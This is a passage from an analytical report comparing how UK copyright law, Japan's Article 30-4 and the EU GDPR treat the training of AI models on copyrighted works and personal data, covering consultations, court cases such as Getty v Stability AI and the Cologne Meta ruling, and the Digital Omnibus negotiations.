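| --- | --- | --- |
| 0. Leave the law alone | 7% | 10% |
| 1. Require licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2. A broad exception with no opt-out | 0.5% | Lowest of the four |
| 3. An exception with an opt-out, plus transparency measures | 3% | 3% |

The survey figures come from the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), and the combined figures from its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Neither set measures public opinion, because people chose whether to respond and more than 3,000 of them used template letters or answers written by campaigning organisations. Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a well-coordinated campaign by high-profile rightholders. The figures do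 show that many creators were now willing to act on a question that had drawn a few dozen responses three years earlier. About 80 officials read every submission, because the government had promised not to use AI for the job.

Both rights holders and AI developers disliked the government's preferred option. UK Music, which represents the British music industry, told the government that "consent must be obtained, never assumed". The Creators' Rights Alliance said that opting out would be impossible for people with many works. Several developers of large models feared that opting out would become so easy that little useful material would remain.

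The UK government could not tell which of them was right. If many rightholders opted out, developers would still need licences for most works of any value, and British start-ups would be in about the same position as now. If few did, because the tools were too difficult or because copies of their works were scattered over other people's websites, the opt-out would have little practical effect. Licences would then be "competing with free", as rightholders put it. The choice between two very different policies depended on how many works rightholders would opt out, and officials had no evidence on that.

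The two sides also meant different things by an opt-out. The Alliance for IP, a coalition of rightholders, wanted a reservation to apply whenever, wherever and however anyone copied the work. Developers wanted a signal on a particular website that their crawlers could read when collecting data from it. OpenAI warned that it would otherwise have to check before every training run whether new reservations affected its data, remove the works concerned, and train again. The developers' version is easier to operate but would not help a photographer in Kneschke's position.

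### The dispute over the Data (Use and Access) Act

While the consultation was open, Parliament was considering the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which covered data sharing and data protection but not AI training. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords as an independent, used the bill to propose that AI companies should have to disclose the copyright works they had used. Her proposal was meant to let authors find out whether their work had been copied, since the right to sue is of little use to them if they can't. It would not have changed what developers were allowed to copy.

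The government argued that it should finish its consultation before legislating. In May 2025 the Lords voted for a transparency amendment by 272 to 125. More than 400 musicians, writers and artists, including Paul McCartney and Elton John, had signed a letter in support. The Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed the amendment on the ground that it would involve public spending. By convention, the Lords do not resist that objection. Kidron then proposed different wording, and the bill passed between the two houses for several more weeks.

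The Lords gave way in June and accepted a compromise, set out in Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*, that became sections 135 and 136 of the Act. These sections required ministers to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. The report had to cover all four options, disclosure, licensing, technical standards and enforcement, and consider models developed abroad. Wilkins's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* (2026) gives the deadline as nine months from 19 June 2025, the day the Act passed.

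The new sections gave authors no new rights. They bind only ministers, who had to publish something. In practice, this meant the government could no longer leave its preferred option open indefinitely.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, but the case did not settle whether training a model in Britain without a licence infringes copyright. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) explains that this was because Stability had trained the model on computers outside the United Kingdom. Shortly before closing submissions, Getty dropped its claim about training, along with its copyright claims about the pictures the model produced.

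The remaining claim was about importing. Under British law, a person can infringe copyright by importing an "infringing copy" or dealing in one in Britain, if they know or have reason to believe it is one. An article made legally abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Parliament wrote these rules in 1988 with things like pirated books and cassettes in mind, and Getty asked the court to apply them to a model's weights.

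In the High Court's judgment of 4 November 2025 in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted part of Getty's argument. Getty had relied on the principle that a statute is "always speaking", meaning that judges should read it in the light of later developments, including new technology. She agreed that an "article" need not be a physical object, so downloadable model weights could count as one.

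The judge refused to stretch the word "copy" to cover the model. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* quotes her answer that "an infringing copy must be a copy". Training had altered the weights, but she found that they did not store Getty's photographs and never had. On this reading, a table of shot lengths compiled from a hundred pirated DVDs is not an infringing copy, even though each DVD is one and the compiler infringed copyright while making the table.

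Other parts of the judgment are less favourable to developers. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the judge noted that offering the weights for download amounted to importation once they were downloaded in Britain. She also thought that Stability would have known or had reason to know that the model was an infringing copy, had it been one, partly because its staff had discussed how often Getty's watermark appeared. A claimant who can prove that a model contains a copy of a work could therefore rely on her reasoning for much of the remaining argument.

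Such proof is possible for some works. Researchers extracted the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz from an early version of Stable Diffusion, and the Publishers Association has pointed to a language model that reproduced passages of a Harry Potter novel word for word. The Munich court had such evidence in the GEMA case, which it decided a week after the English judgment. The two courts disagree less than headlines suggested, because the English judge had no evidence that the model contained any of Getty's pictures.

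Getty appealed. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, a preview of the 2026 hearing, Getty is asking the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable for infringing its copyright in the UK. Even a complete victory could not settle whether training in Britain needs a licence, because Getty gave up that claim at trial. But it could matter a great deal for models trained abroad. If a model can be an infringing copy without containing a copy of the work, almost every large model used in Britain is exposed to the same kind of infringement claim.

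### The report of March 2026 and what followed

The government published the report on 18 March 2026, the day of the deadline. It said it no longer preferred a broad exception with an opt-out, and it proposed not to pursue one without an opt-out either. It did not name a new preferred option. Ministers would gather more evidence, watch the lawsuits abroad, and work with industry on best practice for disclosing training data.

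The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economic assessment that section 135 required, illustrates the likely costs and benefits and lists gaps in the evidence, including on where companies choose to train. The largest developers told the government that they train outside Britain, usually in the United States, and copyright is one factor in that choice, along with energy prices and the supply of computing power. Relaxing British copyright law might therefore attract few of them.

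Rightholders had asked the government to require that models sold in Britain be trained in compliance with British copyright law, wherever the training took place. The government declined for the time being. Such a rule might lead some providers to buy licences, but others might withdraw or delay their models, which many small British firms use to build their products. So the law on foreign training remains as the High Court stated it, subject to the appeal.

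The report left open a narrower exception for science and research, which could cover commercial laboratories and exclude models whose output competes with the works they learned from. This was the most popular of the alternatives that respondents suggested themselves. It would help the pharmaceutical company in the earlier example but not a chatbot developer. The Bioindustry Association argued that the right to analyse lawfully acquired information should not depend on whether a human or a machine reads it. That argument is reasonable for a search for drug side effects, but weaker for a model that goes on to write its own articles.

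Ministers said little more about legislation in the months that followed. In his petition, *Protect creators' rights*, Edward Phelan called for a statutory duty to disclose training works, much as Kidron had. It collected more than 10,000 signatures, enough to require a government reply. The government replied on 27 August 2026, promising to look at best practice on transparency as part of a review announced in March, which is less than the duty Phelan sought.

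Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and digital matters, wrote to the creative industries minister on 13 October. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she asked which minister and department were responsible for the subject after a recent reorganisation of Whitehall. She also asked when the government would begin a consultation on digital replicas (imitations of a person's face or voice), which it had scheduled for the summer, and when it would publish its review of creators' control over their works. Section 29A had not changed since 2014, although ministers had first promised to amend the law more than four years earlier.

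### Japan's Article 30-4

Japan had allowed copying for computer analysis since 2010. In May 2018 its legislature replaced that rule with a more general one, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which took effect in January 2019. The article rests on the idea that copyright protects the money authors earn from people who want to read, watch or listen to their work. If nobody is going to enjoy the copy in this way, making it does not normally harm the author's market.

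Article 30-4 permits the use of a work wherever the purpose is not to enjoy, or let someone else enjoy, the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it. It gives three non-exhaustive examples: testing recording technology, data analysis, and computer processing in which no human perceives the work. The use may go only as far as necessary, and the exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, given the nature and purpose of the work and the way it is used.

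Commercial companies can rely on the Japanese exception as freely as universities can, and rightholders cannot opt out. The British section, like the EU exceptions, covers the making of copies, whereas the Japanese one allows use "in any way", so a company may also hand a dataset to another company for analysis. The Japanese wording is technology-neutral and fits generative AI, which its drafters had hardly seen. Training a language model is a form of statistical analysis, and no person reads the novels in the process.

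Japan's exception is difficult to apply to generative AI because the finished model produces things for people to enjoy. In August 2023, four Japanese associations of newspapers, magazines, book publishers and photographers complained that the legislature had not considered generative AI and that it was unclear when the proviso would protect them. A committee advising the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, responded in March 2024 with non-binding guidance.

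#### Where the guidance draws the line

The committee first said that Article 30-4 does not apply if a developer copies works partly so that people can enjoy the expression in them, even if the developer also copies them for analysis. The developer's aim therefore matters, and it can differ between two rounds of training on the same model.

Suppose a company in Osaka collects fifty million pictures from the web and trains an image generator on them. Article 30-4 covers this. The company then trains the model further on 60 drawings by one manga artist, so that customers can make new pictures of her characters. Because the drawings now serve to reproduce her creative expression, the company needs her permission. It usually wouldn't need permission to imitate only her manner of shading, since copyright does not protect a style. This distinction is hard to apply when an artist's drawings share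 so many features that imitating the style also reproduces recognisable parts of them.

The guidance treats retrieval more strictly than ordinary training. If a chatbot fetches an article to give the user all or part of its wording, Article 30-4 does not cover the copying, because the user will enjoy the expression. Another section of the Japanese Act lets search services show small extracts, so a short quotation beside a link may still be lawful.

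The proviso most clearly applies when a developer copies, without paying, a database that its owner sells for analysis, because the developer is taking what the owner is trying to sell. The guidance extends this to some websites that block AI crawlers. The UK government summarises the position as excluding material behind technical restrictions such as robots.txt, but the Japanese text covers only restrictions that imply the owner sells, or plans to sell, the site's content as data for analysis. On that basis, a newspaper with a licensing business has a good argument, while an illustrator who just doesn't want a machine to learn from her drawings has a much weaker one.

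The guidance does not forbid developers outright to use pirated copies, but it warns that a company that knowingly collects from a pirate site is more likely to be held responsible if its model later produces infringing material. Under the ordinary test, output infringes if it is similar to an existing work and based on that work. If the work was in the training data, a court will normally presume that the output was based on it.

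#### The lawsuits and complaints

The first large Japanese lawsuits concern retrieval. In August 2025 the Yomiuri Shimbun, the country's biggest newspaper, sued the American company Perplexity in the Tokyo District Court for about 2.2 billion yen. It alleged that Perplexity's answer engine had copied 119,467 of its articles between February and June. The Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun sued together later that month, alleging that Perplexity had ignored the instructions in their robots.txt files.

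These cases are relatively favourable to rightholders because, under the guidance, Article 30-4 does not cover answers that reproduce an article's wording. The newspapers must still show that the answers contain their expression and not only the facts. Their case would be harder if a company had only trained on the articles and never displayed any part of them.

In October 2025, the Content Overseas Distribution Association, whose members include large anime and publishing companies, also asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' works without permission. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had launched its video generator Sora 2, and users had begun to make clips with figures that resembled Japanese fictional characters. OpenAI had offered to let rightholders opt out, but the association replied that Japanese law generally requires permission beforehand.

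This is right about a clip that shows a recognisable character. When applied to training, it is hard to reconcile with Article 30-4 unless the association can show that OpenAI wanted the model to reproduce its members' expression or that the training caused them unreasonable harm. The association may also face the obstacle that defeated Getty's main claim, because if OpenAI copied the films in the United States, a Japanese court may have no reason to apply Japanese law to the copying.

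### Who has to act first

The two laws differ on whether a developer may copy a work from the open web without its owner's permission.

| | Britain, section 29A | Japan, Article 30-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial training without a licence | Not allowed | Allowed, within the limits |
| Main limit | Non-commercial research only | No purpose of enjoyment, and no unreasonable harm |
| Acts covered | Copying | Any use |
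| Who must act before training | The developer, by getting a licence | The owner, by restricting access or selling the data |
| Who must act afterwards | The owner, by proving that copying took place in Britain | The owner, by proving enjoyment or unreasonable harm |

The burden shifts only at the stage before training. After training, copyright owners in both countries have to discover what a company copied and then sue. In Britain they must also find a developer that did the copying there, and the largest developers do not copy in Britain.

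Singapore's 2021 exception lacks Japan's unusual enjoyment test, but it also requires copyright owners to act first, by putting their work behind a paywall or some other barrier. It allows computational analysis for commercial and non-commercial purposes if the user has lawful access, and it covers infringing copies if the user did not know that they infringed. The UK government used it as the model when it analysed a broad exception without an opt-out. The burden on owners therefore comes from allowing commercial mining without a licence, while the enjoyment test leaves them with more protection in Japan than in Singapore.

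#### The case for and against the British law

British creators argue that the present law already works where owners can enforce it, and that an exception would remove AI companies' reason to pay. The Independent Publishers' Guild told the government that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in active talks. The Publishers Association cited an estimate that developers spend only 0.1% of their budgets on licensing, which leaves plenty of room for the market to grow.

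The same consultation contains good evidence that the licensing market reaches few individual creators. The Creators' Rights Alliance reported that large AI firms are difficult to approach, even for organisations that represent many people, and that few deals have benefited individuals. Requiring AI firms to ask permission does little for an illustrator if none of them contact her. This weakens the claim that enforcing the current law would be enough, though it does not show that an exception would serve her better.

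Developers say the law only moves training to other countries. The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, wrote that developers will train on British data anyway and "the UK will not see the economic upside". The complaint is strongest in the case of small firms. A company like OpenAI can choose its jurisdiction, but a start-up in Manchester that adapts someone else's model to read building surveys will probably do the work in Britain, where section 29A applies in full.

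#### The case for and against the Japanese law

A law like Japan's attracts developers because they can start work without identifying millions of copyright owners. OpenAI told the British government that companies need legal certainty before they put billions of pounds into long-term infrastructure. But Japan has offered something close to that certainty since 2019, and the UK government still names the United States and China as the places where companies train many of the large models. A permissive copyright law is evidently not enough to attract them. Article 30-4 also gives developers less certainty than its text suggests, because judges will decide case by case what a company's purpose was and what counts as unreasonable harm.

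Creators object that they neither consent nor get paid, even when the resulting model competes with them. Some British respondents argued that broad exceptions fail the three-step test. Defenders of Article 30-4 can reply that its proviso repeats part of that test, but the proviso has so far been read cautiously. Under the guidance, harm mostly means lost sales of data for analysis, and does not include an artist losing commissions because a model can imitate her style.

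A data mining exception may also change how copyright owners publish their work. The British government expected a broad exception to lead more of them to use paywalls and other barriers. Japan's guidance gives owners a legal reason to go further and sell their material as data, because doing so triggers the proviso that limits the exception. Large newspapers can do this, but most individual artists would need a collecting society to do it for them.

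One alternative would let developers train on works without permission but require them to pay. A few respondents to a British government consultation suggested a levy on AI companies, and in December 2025 an Indian government department proposed a compulsory licence with royalties. This would save small copyright owners from having to opt out and small developers from having to seek permission. Someone would still have to set the rate and divide the money among millions of works, and the British government expects that any rate would be hard to agree on.

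British and Japanese law differ most on training and much less on chatbots that look things up. In Britain, a company that downloads a news article to answer a user's question needs a licence unless an exception applies, while in Japan it needs one if the answer is meant to pass on the article's wording. In both countries, a publisher has a stronger claim against a company whose chatbot quotes that day's article than against one that trained a model on ten years of its articles.

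## The GDPR and training on personal data

When an AI company copies a news report about a man's illness, the publisher can invoke copyright, but the man has to rely on data protection law. In the EU, that law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016. It does not mention AI, but it covers any information about an identifiable living person, including facts that copyright does not protect.

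Data protection authorities and a German court have so far accommodated AI training by reinterpreting the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding their interpretation to the regulation. National governments deleted the proposed clause in April 2026 and restored it that autumn. The European Parliament has not yet settled its position.

### Where training breaks the GDPR's assumptions

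The GDPR is easiest to follow for an organisation like a dental clinic, which knows who its patients are and why it needs their data. It can state its purpose in advance, collect only what it needs, tell patients how it uses their data, correct mistakes and delete old records. A developer that scrapes billions of web pages to train a model usually doesn't know who appears in them. It wants as much text as it can get, and nobody can list in advance everything that people will do with the finished model.

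Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. A developer can't get consent from people it can't identify. A contract might cover what a chatbot's users type, but not the strangers named on scraped pages. That leaves legitimate interest, under which a company may process data without consent unless people's interests or rights outweigh its own. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, warns in its *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) against choosing this basis automatically because it seems less constraining than the others. The guidelines also reject the idea that it is a last resort.

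Sensitive data is harder to train on lawfully. Article 9 forbids the processing of "special categories" of data, such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception from a closed list applies. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions, and those for explicit consent and for data that the person has manifestly made public do not cover a blogger's remark about her neighbour's cancer. Even a minor detail can trigger the ban. In 2003, under the GDPR's predecessor, the Court of Justice held that a Swedish parish volunteer's statement on her web page that a colleague had hurt her foot was health data. In 2023, in a case about Meta, it held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* observes that AI training "runs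 straight into this rule".

The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, but a language model produces likely text whether or not it is true. In 2025 Arve Hjalmar Holmen complained to Norway's data protection authority with the help of noyb, a Vienna privacy organisation founded by the lawyer Max Schrems. ChatGPT had falsely described Holmen, a Norwegian, as convicted of murdering two of his children, mixing in correct details about his family and home town. A model has no database entry to correct, so a developer can usually only filter the output or train the model again.

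The same difficulty affects the right to have data erased and the right to object to its use. ZTFR calls the right to object largely theoretical after training, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a model. Objecting before training works better, but only for people who know that a company is about to use their data.

All this would matter less if a trained model contained no personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores only fragments of words and the relations between them, so people can exercise their rights over the training data and the output but not over the model. Evidence of memorisation suggests that models do store at least some personal data. This issue differs from the copyright dispute about weights, because a model that cannot recite a single article may still supply a private person's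 date of birth, which copyright does not protect. If the weights count as personal data, every company that runs a copy of the model needs a legal basis for holding them.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It saw no legal basis for the mass collection of training data. It also objected that OpenAI had not informed the people concerned, that ChatGPT made false statements about them, and that nothing kept young children off the service. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

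In April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do to get the order lifted. It ruled out a contract as the legal basis for training and told OpenAI to choose between consent and legitimate interest. OpenAI chose legitimate interest. It published an explanation for users and non-users, gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data for training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. It said it had no technical means of correcting false statements, so it offered to delete data instead. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

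The Garante had changed OpenAI's conduct in four weeks with a statute that does not mention AI. There is good evidence that the order caused the changes, because OpenAI made them in response to a list of conditions while ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy. The Garante did not make OpenAI retrain the model.

The Garante did not announce a fine until December 2024. It fined OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal basis and for failing to inform people properly, and ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. The Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, three years after the Garante's 2023 order, but OpenAI's changes to its service remained in place.

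The Garante could act alone in 2023 because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU. When a company has one, the authority in the country where it is based takes the lead under the GDPR. OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users in February 2024, which put Ireland's Data Protection Commission in charge, as it already was for Meta and Google. Because it oversaw so many AI developers, the Irish authority had good reason to want European regulators to agree on an interpretation of the GDPR before it made any decisions.

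### Opinion 28/2024

In September 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) when an AI model counts as anonymous, whether developers can rely on legitimate interest, and what happens to a model if its developer trained it unlawfully. The board answered on 17 December in Opinion 28/2024.

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board rejected the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. To claim that a model is anonymous, a developer must show an insignificant chance that anyone could obtain personal data about people in the training set, either by extracting it from the model or through ordinary questions. Data protection authorities must consider all the means that somebody could reasonably be expected to use, including deliberate attacks on the model. They assess each model on its facts, so they can find one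 model anonymous and another trained on the same data not anonymous if the second has memorised more.

On legitimate interest, the board applied the three-step test that it uses in every field.

1. The company must pursue a legitimate interest. The interest has to be lawful, clearly articulated and real at the time, so a vague hope that data may prove useful one day does not count. The board gave the development of a conversational assistant as an example of an interest that can qualify.
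2. The processing must be necessary. It fails this step if the company could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by means that intrude less on people's rights, for instance with less personal data.
3. People's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest. Authorities look at what the data reveals, how the processing may affect people, and whether they could reasonably expect it. Publishing a post openly does not by itself mean that its author expected an AI company to train on it.

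A company that would otherwise fail the third step can add safeguards that go beyond its legal duties. It can mask names, leave out certain websites, or give people time to object between announcing the training and starting it. It can also accept every objection without asking for reasons. The GDPR only requires it to accept objections based on a person's particular situation, and lets it refuse even those if it has compelling grounds.

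If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority can order the developer to change the model or, if that is proportionate, to delete the dataset or the model. A company that deploys someone else's model should check how the developer obtained the data. If the model is truly anonymous, however, the GDPR no longer applies to its later use, so the unlawful training does not make that use unlawful under the regulation.

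The opinion gave developers a usable way to comply, but it left two large gaps. The board offered no figures or thresholds, so a company cannot know in advance whether its safeguards suffice. It also did not address Article 9's rules on sensitive data, which nearly every large scraped dataset contains, so a developer could pass all three steps and still break the law. Courts are also free to disagree with the board, so the opinion protects a company more against an unexpected position by its regulator than against a lawsuit.

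### The Cologne ruling on Meta

The first big test was Meta's 2024 plan to train its models on the public posts of European Facebook and Instagram users. Meta paused the plan that June, after noyb filed complaints in eleven countries and the Irish Data Protection Commission asked it to wait. In April 2025 it announced a revised plan to start training on adults' public posts on 27 May, with a form that users could fill in to object. Users in the United States had no comparable right to refuse.

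The consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta's training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before it was due to start. The court followed the board's three steps and accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis. It found that anonymised or synthetic data would not have served Meta's purpose equally well. In the balancing step, it gave weight to the posts already being public, Meta's plan to remove identifiers such as full names and phone numbers, and users' ability to object or set their posts to private.

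The judges then took up Article 9, which the board had avoided. A user who publishes a post about her own illness has generally made that information public herself, but many posts are about other people. For those, the court held that the ban applies to a particular item only once an affected person asks for its removal. The reasoning resembles the Court of Justice's treatment of search engines, which may index pages containing sensitive data until somebody objects.

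This is a sensible way to make an unworkable rule workable, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2023 ruling on mixed datasets. The analogy is also limited, because a search engine can remove a link quickly, while a developer cannot easily remove a fact from a model's weights. The court was deciding an application for an interim order, so it examined the case only summarily and could not refer the question to the Court of Justice. It rejected the consumer association's application, but its decision does not bind courts elsewhere. The case also concerned a company that trained on its own users' posts and could notify them, whereas a company that scrapes the open web cannot notify the people whose data it collects.

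### Article 88c and its deletion

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed making this reading law through the Digital Omnibus. The other half of the same package, which amended the AI Act, became law in July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, a new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems and models. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data and add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remains in a dataset by accident.

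In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, strongly opposed the new definition in a joint opinion. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as saying it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". On Article 88c, they agreed with the Commission's reading of existing law. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that they thought the article unnecessary and wanted clearer conditions if legislators kept it, while Agence Europe (2026) describes them as in favour, provided there were safeguards. In both accounts, the authorities did not object to the legal basis itself.

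Governments went further than the authorities. Their negotiators amend a proposal in successive drafts, which the country holding the Council's six-month presidency prepares.

| Date | Text | What it did with legitimate interest for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposal | Gave it an article of its own, 88c |
| 20 February 2026 | First Council draft | Kept the supporting recitals |
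| 15 April 2026 | Second Council draft | Deleted Article 88c |
| 21 May 2026 | Later Council draft | Added new wording that AI may rely on it |
| 22 June 2026 | Draft negotiating mandate | Dealt with it in a recital, 33a |
| September 2026 | Leaked draft | Restored it as Article 88 bis |
| 21 October 2026 | Agreed Council position | Kept Article 88 bis, with the right to object |

Several governments disliked the clause because it named a technology. In the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Latvia wrote that Articles 88a to 88c raise concerns about the GDPR's "principle of technological neutrality" and its coherence. A clause for AI also invites requests for similar clauses on later technologies.

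EDRi, a Brussels network of digital rights groups, praised governments in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) for dropping the new definition of personal data and other changes to the GDPR's core. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the April deletion as final. The deletion did not prohibit that use, because Opinion 28/2024 and the Cologne ruling remained in place. A company could still rely on legitimate interest, but without a statute that named AI.

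### How the clause came back

The reversal began under the Cypriot presidency, which had itself deleted the article. Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* that the idea had returned in the draft of 21 May. By June it was in recital 33a of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). Under the recital, processing for AI may rely on legitimate interest "where appropriate", unless people's rights override that interest or another law requires consent. Unlike an article, a recital creates no rule of its own.

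Governments that wanted looser rules thought this did too little. In June, Denmark complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that it was difficult to see any real simplification for AI, partly because Article 88c had been removed. Business groups also pressed for looser rules. The Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, wrote in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. Truth on the Market objected in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that governments were moving reforms out of binding text and into recitals and EDPB guidance, which gave the authorities more influence than before.

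Ireland took over the presidency in July and proposed a full article in September. Schrems told The Irish Times that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI corporations (*Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes*, 2026). noyb later pointed out in *AI* (2026) that most American and Chinese AI companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland.

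Irish interests may have played a part, but they cannot fully explain the outcome. The wording had begun to return under the Cypriot presidency, and *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark as steady supporters of further changes, with the greatest pressure coming from Germany. Three other circumstances help explain the outcome. National leaders had called in March for agreement on all the pending simplification packages by the end of 2026, so governments needed a result. They had already abandoned the new definition of personal data, the change that the authorities fought hardest. Article 88 bis was an easier concession because the authorities accepted the legal reading behind it.

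Spain, Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia had opposed the AI clause, and some countries had asked for an explicit right to object, which the negotiators added to the last draft. Of those four opponents, only Estonia voted against the final position, along with Austria and Germany. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany's complaints included the lack of an impact assessment and the limits on repeated cookie requests. Germany had also failed to win a GDPR exemption for certain companies, charities and individuals. Its vote therefore does not show that it opposed the AI clause.

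### What the Council text would change

According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the agreed Article 88 bis would let companies process personal data without consent, on the basis of legitimate interest, when they develop and operate an AI system or model. They would still have to weigh their interest against people's rights, because the legal basis the article refers to requires it. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal basis.

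Article 21 gives people only a conditional right to object. They must cite grounds relating to their particular situation, and the company can refuse if it shows compelling reasons. The Commission's draft listed an unconditional right to object among the safeguards for AI. The Council's reference extends the ordinary right to cases where a company relies on another legal basis, but it adds nothing when the company relies on legitimate interest, which is the usual case.

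The change to Article 9 goes further. Sensitive data could remain in a training set if its presence is incidental and residual, meaning that the company did not seek it and tried to keep it out. The June mandate spells out how the exception was to work:

- The company must take effective measures to avoid collecting such data, for example by filtering it out at the collection stage.
- If it identifies sensitive data all the same, in the dataset or in the model, it must remove it without undue delay.
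- If removal is technically impossible or would take manifestly disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model, it must keep the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties.
- The exception does not cover sensitive data that people give to an AI system while using it, or data that the company needs for its purpose.

Cornelißen also describes the October text as putting deletion first, with containment where deletion is not technically possible. By adopting this approach, legislators would accept what OpenAI told the Garante in 2023, that developers cannot edit a trained model the way they edit a database.

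One weakness is that a company has to remove only the data it identifies, so a developer that searches its model thoroughly will have more to remove than one that hardly looks. The requirement to take effective measures beforehand limits this problem, but only if an authority inspects them.

### Health details in a web corpus

Suppose a company in Lyon trains a language model on 300 million scraped web pages. One is a parish newsletter with get-well wishes for a retired teacher, giving his full name and mentioning his stroke. Another is from an open patient forum, where a woman writes under her own name about her epilepsy drugs.

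Under today's law, the company starts with the three-step test. Its interest in building a general assistant is lawful and clear. Whether it needs all this data depends on how it collected the pages. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), published for consultation in July, suggest precise collection criteria, filters, and the exclusion of sites that structurally contain certain types of data or clearly oppose scraping. A patient forum is a natural candidate for exclusion. The company probably doesn't have to write to the teacher, because the duty to inform people individually does not apply where it would take disproportionate effort, but it should publish a notice.

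The company then needs an exception under Article 9. It can argue that the woman manifestly made her illness public, though an authority might answer that she was speaking to fellow patients. The teacher didn't write the newsletter and never consented, so no exception clearly applies to him. On the strict reading of the 2023 judgment, the mention of his stroke makes the entire dataset unlawful. On the Cologne reading, the company only has to act once he complains. A French judge could choose either reading, and the company will find out which only after it has paid for training.

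A year later the teacher finds that the chatbot mentions his stroke, and he asks the company to erase his data. The company can delete the newsletter from its stored dataset and block the answer, but removing the information from the weights may require retraining the model. If the data can still be extracted, the model is not anonymous, and an authority could in principle order measures as severe as deleting it. No authority is likely to order that over one newsletter, but the company can't point to a provision that rules it out.

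The Council text would settle most of this for the teacher's data. If the company filtered its pages properly and the newsletter slipped through, the information about the stroke would count as incidental and residual. The company would have to remove it once it was found, or else keep it out of the chatbot's answers. But if the company chose the patient forum to make its model better at medical questions, it wanted the health data in the woman's post. The new exception would not apply, and the company would again have to argue that she made the information public.

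| | Today | Council text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training without consent | Allowed by legitimate interest, on the authorities' reading | Allowed by legitimate interest, in the GDPR itself |
| Stroke in a newsletter that slipped past the filters | Unclear, because courts could read Article 9 either way | Allowed, with a duty to remove or contain it |
| Forum chosen for its health content | Needs an existing exception | Needs an existing exception |
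| Data that cannot be removed from the model | No specific rule | Must not reach outputs or third parties |
| Diagnosis that a user types into the chatbot | Needs an existing exception | Needs an existing exception |

Today the teacher has an arguable case that the company should never have trained on data about his illness. Under the Council text, a careful company could lawfully train on that data, and his remedy would be a filter whose reliability he cannot check.

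### Certainty for companies or licence to train

In its response to the October vote, noyb claims that processing "in the context of AI" would become lawful automatically and that companies' profits would typically override people's rights. This overstates the text as Cornelißen describes it, because the balancing test remains. But noyb is right that the references to existing duties add little protection, and that the clause reaches far beyond chatbot developers. It would apply to people who were never customers of an AI company, and to things they wrote decades ago. It would cover the operation of AI systems as well as their development, and much ordinary software now includes an AI component.

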